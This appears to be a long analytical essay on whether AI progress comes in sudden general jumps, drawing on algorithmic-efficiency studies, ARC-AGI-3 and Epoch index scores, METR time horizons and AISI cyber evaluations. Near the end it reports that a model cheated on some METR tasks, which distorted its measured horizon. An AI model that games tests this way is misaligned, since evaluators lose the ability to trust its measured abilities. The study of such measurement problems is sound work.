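If review limits output, gains should shrink from one stage to the next and queues should lengthen. Writing more code with AI should add little finished software until review speeds up. If the cause is slow adoption, gains should grow as people become more experienced with AI, and finished output should catch up after a delay, starting where AI already does most of the work. Office computers followed this pattern between the 1970s and 1990s, raising productivity only after firms had reorganised their work around them.

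The shrinking gains on GitHub and the longer waits for review clearly support the bottleneck explanation, but there is also evidence of slow spread. At the company with the doubling target, the effect of AI grew from about 1.5 times after three months of use to nearly 2 times after nine. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that 95 per cent of the firms in Chen and Stratton's sample had introduced agents, but that the agents were responsible for only 10.8 per cent of pull requests. At the company with the target, about 90 per cent of pull requests were labelled as written by AI. The two counts probably define AI's work differently, but the gap is still large enough to matter, because a tool responsible for about a tenth of pull requests could hardly have transformed a firm's output.

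The two explanations also overlap. The company with the target got past its bottleneck mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing, so using AI at a second stage relieved the pressure created by using it at the first. I think the bottleneck explains the present figures better, but how long it lasts will depend on how quickly AI spreads to reviewing and testing.

The most recent data come from METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study published at the end of November. Researchers randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that users of Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Gains on single tasks are therefore still growing from model to model, but both explanations predict this, so the data don't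 settle which is right.

A better test would count finished features per developer at a company where AI already writes most of the code. The study by He and colleagues covered such a company but had no data from its project-tracking system. Chen and Stratton had tracking data, but mostly from firms where agents did little of the work.

Brooks's forecast ran only to 1996, but one can hold AI to the same standard of a tenfold gain within a decade. If the decade starts with the first widely used coding assistant in 2022, AI has until 2032. This generously treats everything since 2022 as a single development. To meet the standard, AI would have to speed up at least nine-tenths of the work, including much of the reviewing and deciding what to build.

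## Training methods for language models: where the efficiency gains came from

Developers have become far more efficient at training the language models that AI coding tools run on. By a widely quoted estimate, reaching a given level of performance took about 22,000 times less computation in 2023 than in 2012. This gain would resemble the progress of solvers if it came from hundreds of small inventions, but if most of it came from one invention, that invention would be a serious candidate for a large general improvement made in a single step.

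A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers it stores, so that it predicts a huge sample of text better. Researchers score the predictions by their loss, which is lower when the model gives the right token a higher probability. Loss is a fairly broad measure, because predicting all kinds of text takes grammar, facts and some reasoning. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Training a notable model of 2023 took around 10²² operations.

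### The compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain of a new training method is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same result. If the old method needs 300 units of compute to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 100, the gain is three. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a tenfold gain doesn't make the model ten times better.

The 22,000-fold figure goes back to *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula in which loss depends on the number of parameters and the amount of training text. The formula represents better methods as yearly growth in the effective size of the model and its data. They estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly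 5 to 14 months.

Ho and colleagues' preferred formula assumes that better methods help small and large training runs by the same factor. They also tried versions in which newer methods benefited more from extra compute, and these fitted the data almost as well. They therefore couldn't tell from the historical data whether the gains depended on scale.

### Removing methods one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to find where the gains came from, described in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with a small, 3.6-million-parameter version of the modern transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Then they replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

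| Newer component | Its job | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer's main calculation instead of after it | Keeps the numbers passing between layers in a steady range | 1.87 times |
| AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | Sets how far each parameter moves after an error | 1.67 times |
| Rotary position encoding instead of sinusoidal | Represents the order of the tokens | 1.44 times |
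| SwiGLU activation instead of GeLU | Sets how strongly each unit responds to its input | 1.17 times |
| A simpler normalisation formula | As in the first row | 1.09 times |
| A newer learning-rate schedule | Varies the size of the adjustments during training | Under 1.05 times |

None of these changes doubled efficiency, and together they achieved less than their separate gains suggest. Excluding the optimiser, the separate gains multiply to a factor of 3.55, but when Gundlach and colleagues undid all those changes at once, the difference was only a factor of 1.33. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading design before it. There the separate gains multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the measured improvement was a factor of 7.9.

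They suggest the analogy of putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might run much worse there than in a Model T because it doesn't fit the other parts, so the test would exaggerate how much engines had improved. Multiplying a long list of gains, each measured on an otherwise modern system, can overstate the total in the same way.

Other studies suggest further gains from better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. Even with generous allowances for all three, the total gain at this scale is about 76 times. The 22,000 figure is nearly 300 times larger.

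### Gains that grow with compute

An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, processes text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary of the earlier tokens. A transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, uses every earlier token directly when it processes each new one. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs.

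The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as training runs got bigger. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The benefit of later changes to the transformer did not grow in this way. With four of those changes removed, the transformer's loss fell almost as fast with added compute as it did with them in place.

A short derivation shows how a gain can grow with scale. Some loss is irreducible, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and the rest falls as a power of the compute C. Suppose this remaining loss is aC^(−α) for the old method and bC^(−β) for the new one. If the old method uses compute C, the new one matches it with some other amount C′, where

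bC′^(−β) = aC^(−α)

Solving for C′ gives C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β). The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the two amounts:

f(C) = C/C′ = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1−α/β)

If the exponents α and β are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger than α, the gain grows with compute.

The fitted values for the LSTM are a = 39.7 and α = 0.067. For the transformer with the later changes undone, they are b = 74.9 and β = 0.089. Then α/β is 0.753, and the formula becomes

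f(C) = 0.0008 × C^0.247

The transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM is about 7-fold when the LSTM's training run takes 10¹⁶ operations, and about 220-fold when it takes 10²². Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's training compute multiplies the gain by about 1.8, even if the transformer itself doesn't improve.

The estimated gain also depends on whether the calculation starts from the LSTM's compute or the transformer's. An LSTM would need far more than 10²² operations to match a transformer trained with 10²², and the gap is wider at that larger scale. For a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² operations, the same two curves give a gain of about 1,400-fold. Gundlach and colleagues' headline figures agree with their fitted curves only when the calculation starts from the transformer's compute.

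Loss falls slowly with compute on both curves. Even for the modern transformer, whose exponent is 0.093, ten times the compute removes only about a fifth of the reducible loss.

### A reconstructed gain of 3,360 times

To compare their results with the 22,000-fold estimate, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for 2023. They arrived at a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012, which is roughly the product of three factors:

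- 352 times from replacing LSTMs with transformers
- 3.7 times from rebalancing model size and data
- 2.6 times from everything else, mostly mixture-of-experts designs

The rebalancing corrected a mistake in how developers divided compute between model size and training text. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so for a given amount of compute, a bigger model means less text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 a DeepMind team found that the two should grow about equally, by 3.2 times each, and trained a model called Chinchilla to test this. The two rules give similar results at moderate scale but diverge in larger runs. The factor of 3.7 is calculated from the published formulas and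 assumes that developers followed the first rule until the second appeared. For many models, it is unclear which rule the developers used.

Because the gains multiply, their shares are easiest to compare in orders of magnitude. The reconstructed gains total about 3.5 orders of magnitude, of which 72 per cent come from the transformer and another 16 per cent from rebalancing. The reconstruction falls short of the 22,000-fold gain by a factor of 6.5, which better data, many small inventions or an error in the exponents could explain.

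The extrapolation is the weakest part of this argument. Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 estimate, discussed an earlier version of the experiments in Epoch AI's newsletter and called it heroic to extend the curves five orders of magnitude past the data. Over that distance, a small error in the exponents changes the result greatly. If the loss at 10¹⁶ operations is held fixed, the total gain ranges from 485 to 35,860 times as the gap between the exponents varies by a quarter in either direction. The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs. But in each of these variations, the transformer and rebalancing still supply most of the gain.

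If the reconstruction is roughly right, progress was much slower for people with little compute. At 10¹⁶ operations, training methods became perhaps 20 times more efficient, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give in ten years.

A steady trend in efficiency can come from a single invention that becomes more valuable as developers spend more on compute. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines that developers switched to transformers in 2018 and afterwards changed nothing except the amount of compute. Measured against LSTMs, their methods would still seem to improve every year. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar case, in which the same series of models improves by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers.

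### Was the transformer a general jump?

The transformer's inventors first tested it on translation, but it has proved useful for many other kinds of task. Developers use it for speech, images and computer code, and a modified version is part of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes.

A general improvement also needs gains of similar size across those uses, and the evidence for that is thin. The closest match to text is speech, where a 2021 study cited by Gundlach and colleagues found that transformers also improved faster with scale than LSTMs at modelling speech sounds. In image recognition, the earlier standard was the convolutional network, a stronger rival to the transformer than the LSTM was. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimates that, of the gain in accuracy between ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and a large vision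 transformer, 43 per cent came from more compute, 35 per cent from better methods and 21 per cent from more data. The 35 per cent covers every change of method between the two models, so the transformer's own share was probably smaller.

The gain in images also seems to depend on scale. Erdil and Besiroglu describe an experiment in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave a miniature vision transformer only as much compute as a well-known digit-reading network from 1989, and the transformer performed poorly.

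Whether the transformer was a jump in language modelling depends on how fast efficiency was already improving. Gundlach and colleagues estimate its efficiency gain at about 77 times at 2017 compute levels. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives 10 to 50 times at large scale. If compute needs had already been halving every eight months, a gain of 77 times would equal about four years of progress, which is too small for AI Impacts to report. But that rate is an average over a period that includes the transformer, so the earlier trend may have been slower. If efficiency had been improving by 30 per cent a year, the same gain would equal about 17 years of progress, a moderate jump.

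A transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, while an LSTM has to process them in order. This saves time on chips that do many multiplications in parallel, but these figures leave out that saving because compute-equivalent gain is measured in operations rather than hours.

The transformer therefore comes closer to a general jump than most algorithms do, at least for text and speech. But most of its 352-fold gain accumulated over the years after 2017, as developers spent more on compute.

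### Changes that fail to carry over

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that every leading AI company regularly finds ways to train models with less compute. Many reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2, some by about 2 and a few by about 10, by his account. Outsiders can't check this, and a gain found in one setting may not carry over to another. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI's newsletter.

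The choice of optimiser brings a real but modest gain, and its size depends on the network and the tuning. AdamW and the closely related Adam are standard for transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimisers, including plain gradient descent. Some researchers have found that plain gradient descent nearly matches them on transformers too, with the right settings. Gundlach and colleagues used the settings recommended in that work and still found AdamW 1.67 times as efficient. They also found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with plain gradient descent when training on more than 128 text samples at a time. In their scaling runs, AdamW's advantage stayed roughly constant as compute grew.

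Estimated gains from other components vary as well. The 44 per cent gain from rotary position encoding compares with 10 to 30 per cent in one earlier study and about 70 per cent in another. Josephson's team tested several changes on a model with 165 million parameters. Three that seemed to work at any scale together cut compute by a factor of about 3.5. A fourth, multi-query attention, did not reduce training compute. It reduces the memory a transformer needs, which matters a great deal only in large models.

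A test on small models can therefore understate a change as well as overstate it. In the reconstruction, mixture-of-experts designs give a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one estimate of a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations and another of a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰, both rising with compute. The estimates differ widely, but if either is right, mixture-of-experts designs, like the transformer and rebalancing, became more valuable with scale.

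These examples don't give a failure rate, because researchers mostly retest changes that are already popular and rarely return to abandoned ones.

### The case for better data

The experiments with LSTMs and transformers all used the same text, so they couldn't measure gains from better text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, varied both the text and the recipe for building and training a model. They used seven published recipes, one for each year from 2019 to 2025, and seven public collections of text from the same years. They trained models with up to 10¹⁹ operations and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions.

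Over the whole period, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of only 3.7. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 collection drew on a much larger part of the web, using a program trained to pick out the pages most likely to improve a model.

This conflicts less with the case for the transformer than it might seem to, because the oldest recipe, GPT-2's, already used a transformer. The comparison therefore starts after the switch from LSTMs. A 3.7-fold gain from six years of later recipes fits well with the small gains Gundlach and colleagues found from changes made after 2017.

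The combined gain was again smaller than the product of the separate gains. Patel and Han report a combined improvement of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12 times and 3.7 times gives about 44.

Gains from data may also be narrower than gains from a better network. The Pile, a newer collection, did much worse than the 2019 one. It includes medical papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, which probably help little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. Patel and Han expect that very different data would have done well on coding tests.

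Filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text as well as good. Forethought cites a study that found that filtering helped at low compute but hurt once compute was high enough. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, which limits what better selection can achieve. Their experiments don't cover text written by experts or generated by other models, which companies now spend heavily on.

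### How fast training methods are improving

Recent estimates of the yearly gain range from less than 1.5 times to 60 times, largely because they measure different things.

Byrnes gives one of the lowest estimates of these gains. He thinks that, apart from the transformer and rebalancing, improvements to the learning algorithm itself have probably added less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. His estimate excludes improvements in data, changes that allow longer texts, and engineering that makes better use of particular chips. He acknowledges that he has no experience of training language models, and he is interested in a different kind of learning algorithm that he expects to replace them.

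As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of tests. Training it cost $73, about 600 times less than the roughly $43,000 spent on GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, learning algorithms for 5, engineering for 2.5 and data for 8. These are guesses chosen to fit the total, so they show only that his view is possible. The three factors other than hardware imply a 100-fold gain in seven years, or about 1.9 times a year.

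The estimate at the other end of the range comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For each of a series of scores on an index of AI tests, it tracks the least compute any model had needed to reach that score between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. In one example, a Chinese model used about a tenth of the compute of a model the same company had released seven and a half months earlier, and scored higher.

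A critic who replied to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took the wide range of rates for single scores, from about 2 to 30,000 times a year, as a sign that the method was unreliable. The critic also objected that some models had used a lot of compute to make up for poor methods, which made their successors look efficient. Leaving out two such models reduced the average from 57 to 44 times a year and left the median at 16. The critic accepted, however, that 3 times a year was too low for this kind of progress.

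Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's newsletter, is now that efficiency improves about tenfold a year. Unlike his 2024 estimate, this includes post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. He finds such a fast rate hard to explain by algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient, yet their designs are fairly similar. He thinks better data and gains that grow with scale both contribute, but he isn't sure they are enough to explain the rate.

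| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Learning algorithms since 2018, without the transformer or rebalancing | Under about 1.3 times | Nearly 9 years or more |
| Patel and Han | Recipes and data at 10¹⁹ operations, 2019–2025 | 1.57 times | 5 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Identified methods as compute grew, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times | 3 years |
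| Ho and colleagues | All methods before post-training, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times | 2.2 years |
| Ho in Epoch AI's newsletter | All training, including post-training | 10 times (80% interval 2–50) | 1 year |
| MIRI | Matching a level that another model has already reached | 20 times (80% interval 2–200) | 9 months |

The last row gives the MIRI researcher's overall view, which is more cautious than the 60 in the title. The rate in the fourth row is based on the assumption that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and Ho accepts that correcting this could make the rate much lower.

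The highest estimates of efficiency gains are the least relevant to a general jump at the frontier. A developer who wants to match an existing model can train a smaller one on its answers, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of a model called BERT while using about 3 per cent of the compute, a more than thirtyfold reduction. This was possible only because BERT already existed. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing level of ability, but doesn't by itself produce the first model at a higher level.

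## AI models in 2026: single tests against broad measures

Training efficiency measures how few resources developers need to reach a given level of ability. To see whether ability itself ever jumps, we have to look at the best models' test scores. In 2026 the top score on one much-discussed test rose from 0.5 per cent to 62.7 per cent in about six months, while an index that combines many tests kept rising at roughly its usual rate.

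### ARC-AGI-3

The test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out the controls, the rules and how to win by trying things. *Schema* (2026) counts 25 public games with 183 levels, 55 semi-private games that the organisers use for official scores, and 55 private ones for a competition. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them.

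The score for a completed level depends on how many actions the player took:

level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

In an example from the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a person needs 10 actions and a model needs 100, so the model scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more in the score. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that thinking doesn't lower the score, because only actions in the game count.

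Squaring efficiency makes progress look larger. A model that finishes every level with ten times as many actions as a person scores 1 per cent, while one that needs only a quarter more actions than a person scores 64 per cent, so an eightfold gain in efficiency raises the score 64-fold. Early models also scored zero on the many levels they failed to finish.

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50 per cent, according to the April revision of its paper. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in early September. The best score rose by about 7.4 points a month from March to July. At that rate, Astra's further gain of 32.5 points would have taken 4.4 months, but it took six weeks. That puts Astra about three months ahead of the trend, though a trend based on two scores is unreliable. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6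 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* nevertheless calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities".

The way models fail may explain part of the sudden rise. Once a leading model works out a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to solve the games eventually, but with many more actions than people need. A modest improvement in working out rules can therefore raise a model's score on a level from zero to nearly full marks. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, rather than planning, determines the scores. If so, a model that got better at reading the grids would improve on many games at once, but might improve little at work that doesn't involve grids.

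### Why 99.9 per cent is a different result

ARC Prize also reported a score of 99.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The two results come from different harnesses, the programs that pass the game to the model and send back its actions. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for long sessions, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense the conversation when it gets long.

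These features made more difference than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. Many reports, including TNW's own, compared the 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol had used the Standard harness. On that harness, the gain was from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, still a factor of eight.

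The higher score is valid and may be closer to what customers get, since they can also use OpenAI's features. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown in July that retaining reasoning and condensing the conversation greatly improved Sol's results. With these settings, Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness. Part of the apparent rise from 7.8 to 99.9 per cent therefore comes from settings that also help an older model.

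In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the Standard harness and 100 per cent with the adapter, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The adapter run cost about $4,100, compared with nearly $19,000 for the September run that scored 99.9 per cent. When ARC Prize launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove that a model was AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much real work lacks.

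### Cyber tasks

Some models also did much better than expected at cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on self-contained tasks that involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. It records how long an expert would need for each task, using measured times for over a third of the tasks and expert estimates for the rest. It then uses each model's success rates to calculate its 80 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task the model is expected to complete 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

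In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months for the best models. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. AISI doesn't know whether they are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

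It is also hard to tell how far above the trend they were, because the tasks weren't long enough. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of the six on every attempt. Both had a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, which AISI sets partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon.

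AISI also tests whether models can carry out a long attack from start to finish on two simulated company networks. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one of them in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the attack on the other network, in 3 of 10 attempts. It did this in a newer version than AISI had first tested, so such gains can occur between versions of the same model. But the networks are small and have no active defences.

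METR's tests of software work, which is related to cybersecurity but broader, provide a rough check on how general the gain was. From METR's results, AISI estimates that the 80 per cent time horizon for software tasks was doubling every 4.2 months if Mythos Preview is excluded and every 4 months if it is included. Mythos Preview therefore barely changed the software trend, although it broke the cyber trend. This is weak evidence that the gain was concentrated in cybersecurity, because one model can't move a fitted trend very far and METR was also running out of tasks that were hard enough.

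### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A broad measure of AI ability can't just average test scores, because some tests are much harder than others and few models take all of them. Tests also stop being informative once the best models score close to the maximum, which Epoch AI finds tends to happen within one to three years. Epoch's index, the ECI, uses item response theory, a method from education that lets examiners compare pupils who sat different exams.

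Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes estimating a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each test. Tests also differ in slope, α, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. In the usual form of item response theory, these are related by

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Suppose a test has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 should score 27 per cent, a model at 160 should score 73 per cent and one at 170 should score 88 per cent. A program looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the scores. If strong models fail a test, the program gives it a high difficulty, and a model that passes it gets more credit.

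GPT-5, released in August 2025, has 150 points by definition. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points, and another Epoch AI page gives it 167. The rise from GPT-5 works out to 15 or 16 points a year. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. On that line, Astra should have scored about 165, so it was only a month or two ahead.

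The steps between record-holders were also small. Astra was 2 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, a lead equal to about seven weeks of progress. In December 2024 OpenAI's o1 scored 6 points more than o1-mini had three months earlier, and was about two months ahead of the later trend. Many of these scores are uncertain by a few points. The 90 per cent interval for o1, for example, runs from 140.9 to 143.7.

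Reasoning models seem to have increased the rate of progress more than they caused a jump. The frontier has improved by 14 points a year since they arrived, while models without reasoning have improved by only 6 points a year.

Scores on single tests continued to rise faster than broad measures in November. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6 per cent for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Its score on FrontierSWE v2, a software test, was 69.9 per cent, up from 56.3. GPT-6.2 Astra came out eight days after Fable 5.2 and scored 41 per cent on another robotics test, about twice the previous best, but Mowshowitz reports that Astra only matched Fable on Epoch AI's index.

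### One ability or several?

A single score for each model makes sense only if models that are good at one kind of test tend to be good at the others. Statisticians would say that such scores share a common factor. If models instead have several separate abilities, the index averages over them.

There is evidence of both general and narrow improvement. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 170 points in maths and 164 in software engineering. If the two scales are comparable, the six-point gap equals about five months of progress at the frontier. The gap is small compared with the 29 points by which the best overall score has risen since September 2024, so most of the progress seems to be shared between the two fields. But it is large enough to change which model is best, because Fable 5.1 beats Astra in software engineering with 167 points, although Astra leads overall.

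An independent rebuild of the index separated ability into four kinds: solving unfamiliar problems, scientific knowledge and reasoning, carrying out tasks as an agent, and answering the questions in older tests. By its estimates, the best models of mid-2026 had passed even the strongest human group in science, though this may reflect wide recall more than research skill. As agents, they were about level with a skilled generalist, while human experts still led on unfamiliar problems. The exact positions are uncertain because four of the ten runs placed the human groups slightly differently.

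A common factor wouldn't prove that there is a single underlying ability. Among children aged five to fifteen, taller ones tend to know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age. Similarly, a newer model has usually had more compute, more data and more practice at every skill its developer cares about, so its maths and coding scores would rise together even if different teams had worked on each. Solvers for planning problems became broadly faster in this way, through many narrow methods.

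Ordinary office work is another check on how well test scores predict performance on other tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of its index. This is some evidence that the tests leave out something important, but a model could have become much better since last year and still fall short of that standard.

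Some skills seem to get worse. GPT-6.2 Astra had just scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, but Mowshowitz quotes the company Every, whose 30-person team tried the model and called it "a real step back for writing". That is one team's opinion.

### How the index could miss a jump

A straight line on the index can represent very fast progress. If 5 points still correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon, a rise of 14 points a year means the horizon grows about sevenfold every year. A sudden tenfold gain would add about 17 points, and GPT-6 Astra would have scored around 181 instead of 166.

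The index could have missed a jump that big if its tests were saturated. On the example test with a difficulty of 150, a model at 190 points should score 98.2 per cent and one at 200 points 99.3 per cent, so a 10-point gain barely shows. A perfect score is even less informative because the formula never quite reaches 100 per cent, so any capability that is high enough would fit it.

A common remedy is to clip scores of 100 per cent, replacing them with a slightly lower number. On the example test, a score of 99 per cent implies a capability 46 points above the test's difficulty, while 99.9 per cent implies 69 points. The choice between them therefore changes the model's index score by 23 points, at least if there is no other test to go by. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new version of the index with better-justified estimates of uncertainty.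 *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) argues that the choice of clipping still affects the new version.

Harder tests are the best protection against missing a jump in capability, because a much more capable model would stand out on them. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that these tests are more informative about general ability and that the index has no maximum. But someone has to write tests that the best models fail, and until then the index can be slow to show a jump.

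The score also depends on which tests are included. If a model suddenly became ten times better at running a shop, but no test covered anything similar, its score wouldn't change. If the collection contained too many maths tests, a model that improved only at maths would seem to have improved more generally than it had. According to the FAQ, a highly specialised model can score low despite being very capable in its own field.

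These problems make the index a poor guide to small jumps. A general jump of 17 points is easier to detect, because it should have raised scores on every test that still had room for improvement. Astra made a large gain on ARC-AGI-3, but it was behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering, which is hard to reconcile with a sudden tenfold gain in everything.

### Time horizons

Ratios between time horizons are meaningful, unlike ratios between index scores. METR usually reports the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In its January table, GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. A correction in March lowered the recent figures by up to 20 per cent. The horizon more than tripled in six months, but this took two successive models, and neither improvement was close to tenfold.

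If the horizon doubles every four months, a tenfold gain takes

4 months × log₂ 10 = 13.3 months

Few broad abilities of any technology have grown that fast, but the gain accumulated over several new models. Even a single model that raised the horizon tenfold would be only about a year ahead of this trend, which is too little for AI Impacts to report.

The horizon also covers a narrower range of work than the index, because METR's tasks are mostly software work. A tenfold longer horizon does not mean ten times as much useful output, as the small rise in finished software shows. The horizon is also only a rough guide to which tasks a model can do. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard.

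The longest time horizon estimates are the least reliable. In January 2026, METR increased the number of its tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). METR says a progress report for February already described the enlarged collection as "nearly saturated". Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the collection's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer.

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated on some tasks, which made its time horizon even harder to measure. The horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, so the way METR scores cheating could hide a tenfold jump or create the appearance of one.

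## The human mind, farming and industry: were these general jumps?

Most of the sudden gains so far have been narrow, while the large general gains, such as those in processors and AI models, came in many steps. The best candidates for an exception are the human mind, farming and industry, which all came long before computers. Human brains are only three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but humans can do far more, including landing on the Moon. Farming and industry later made the whole world economy grow faster. All three eventually had very general effects, so the dispute is mainly about how suddenly those effects came and what caused them.

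### Yudkowsky's argument from evolution

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses human evolution to argue that general ability can rise very fast. Natural selection has no foresight, and it worked much the same way throughout mammalian evolution. Yet in about five million years it turned *Australopithecus*, a small-brained relative of the chimpanzee, into modern humans. This didn't take a brain a hundred times larger, and the later improvements don't seem to have taken ten times as long as the earlier ones. Yudkowsky concludes that the returns from improving a mind did not diminish steeply. If a process without foresight could achieve this much, a mind that deliberately redesigned itself might achieve far more.

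He also argues from the energy that brains use, which in humans is about 20 per cent of the body's total. If a mutation let the brain do the same thinking with 19 per cent, and extra thinking were hardly worth having, the brain would shrink, just as someone whose rooms are already bright enough spends less on lighting when bulbs improve. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so better-organised brains must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile.

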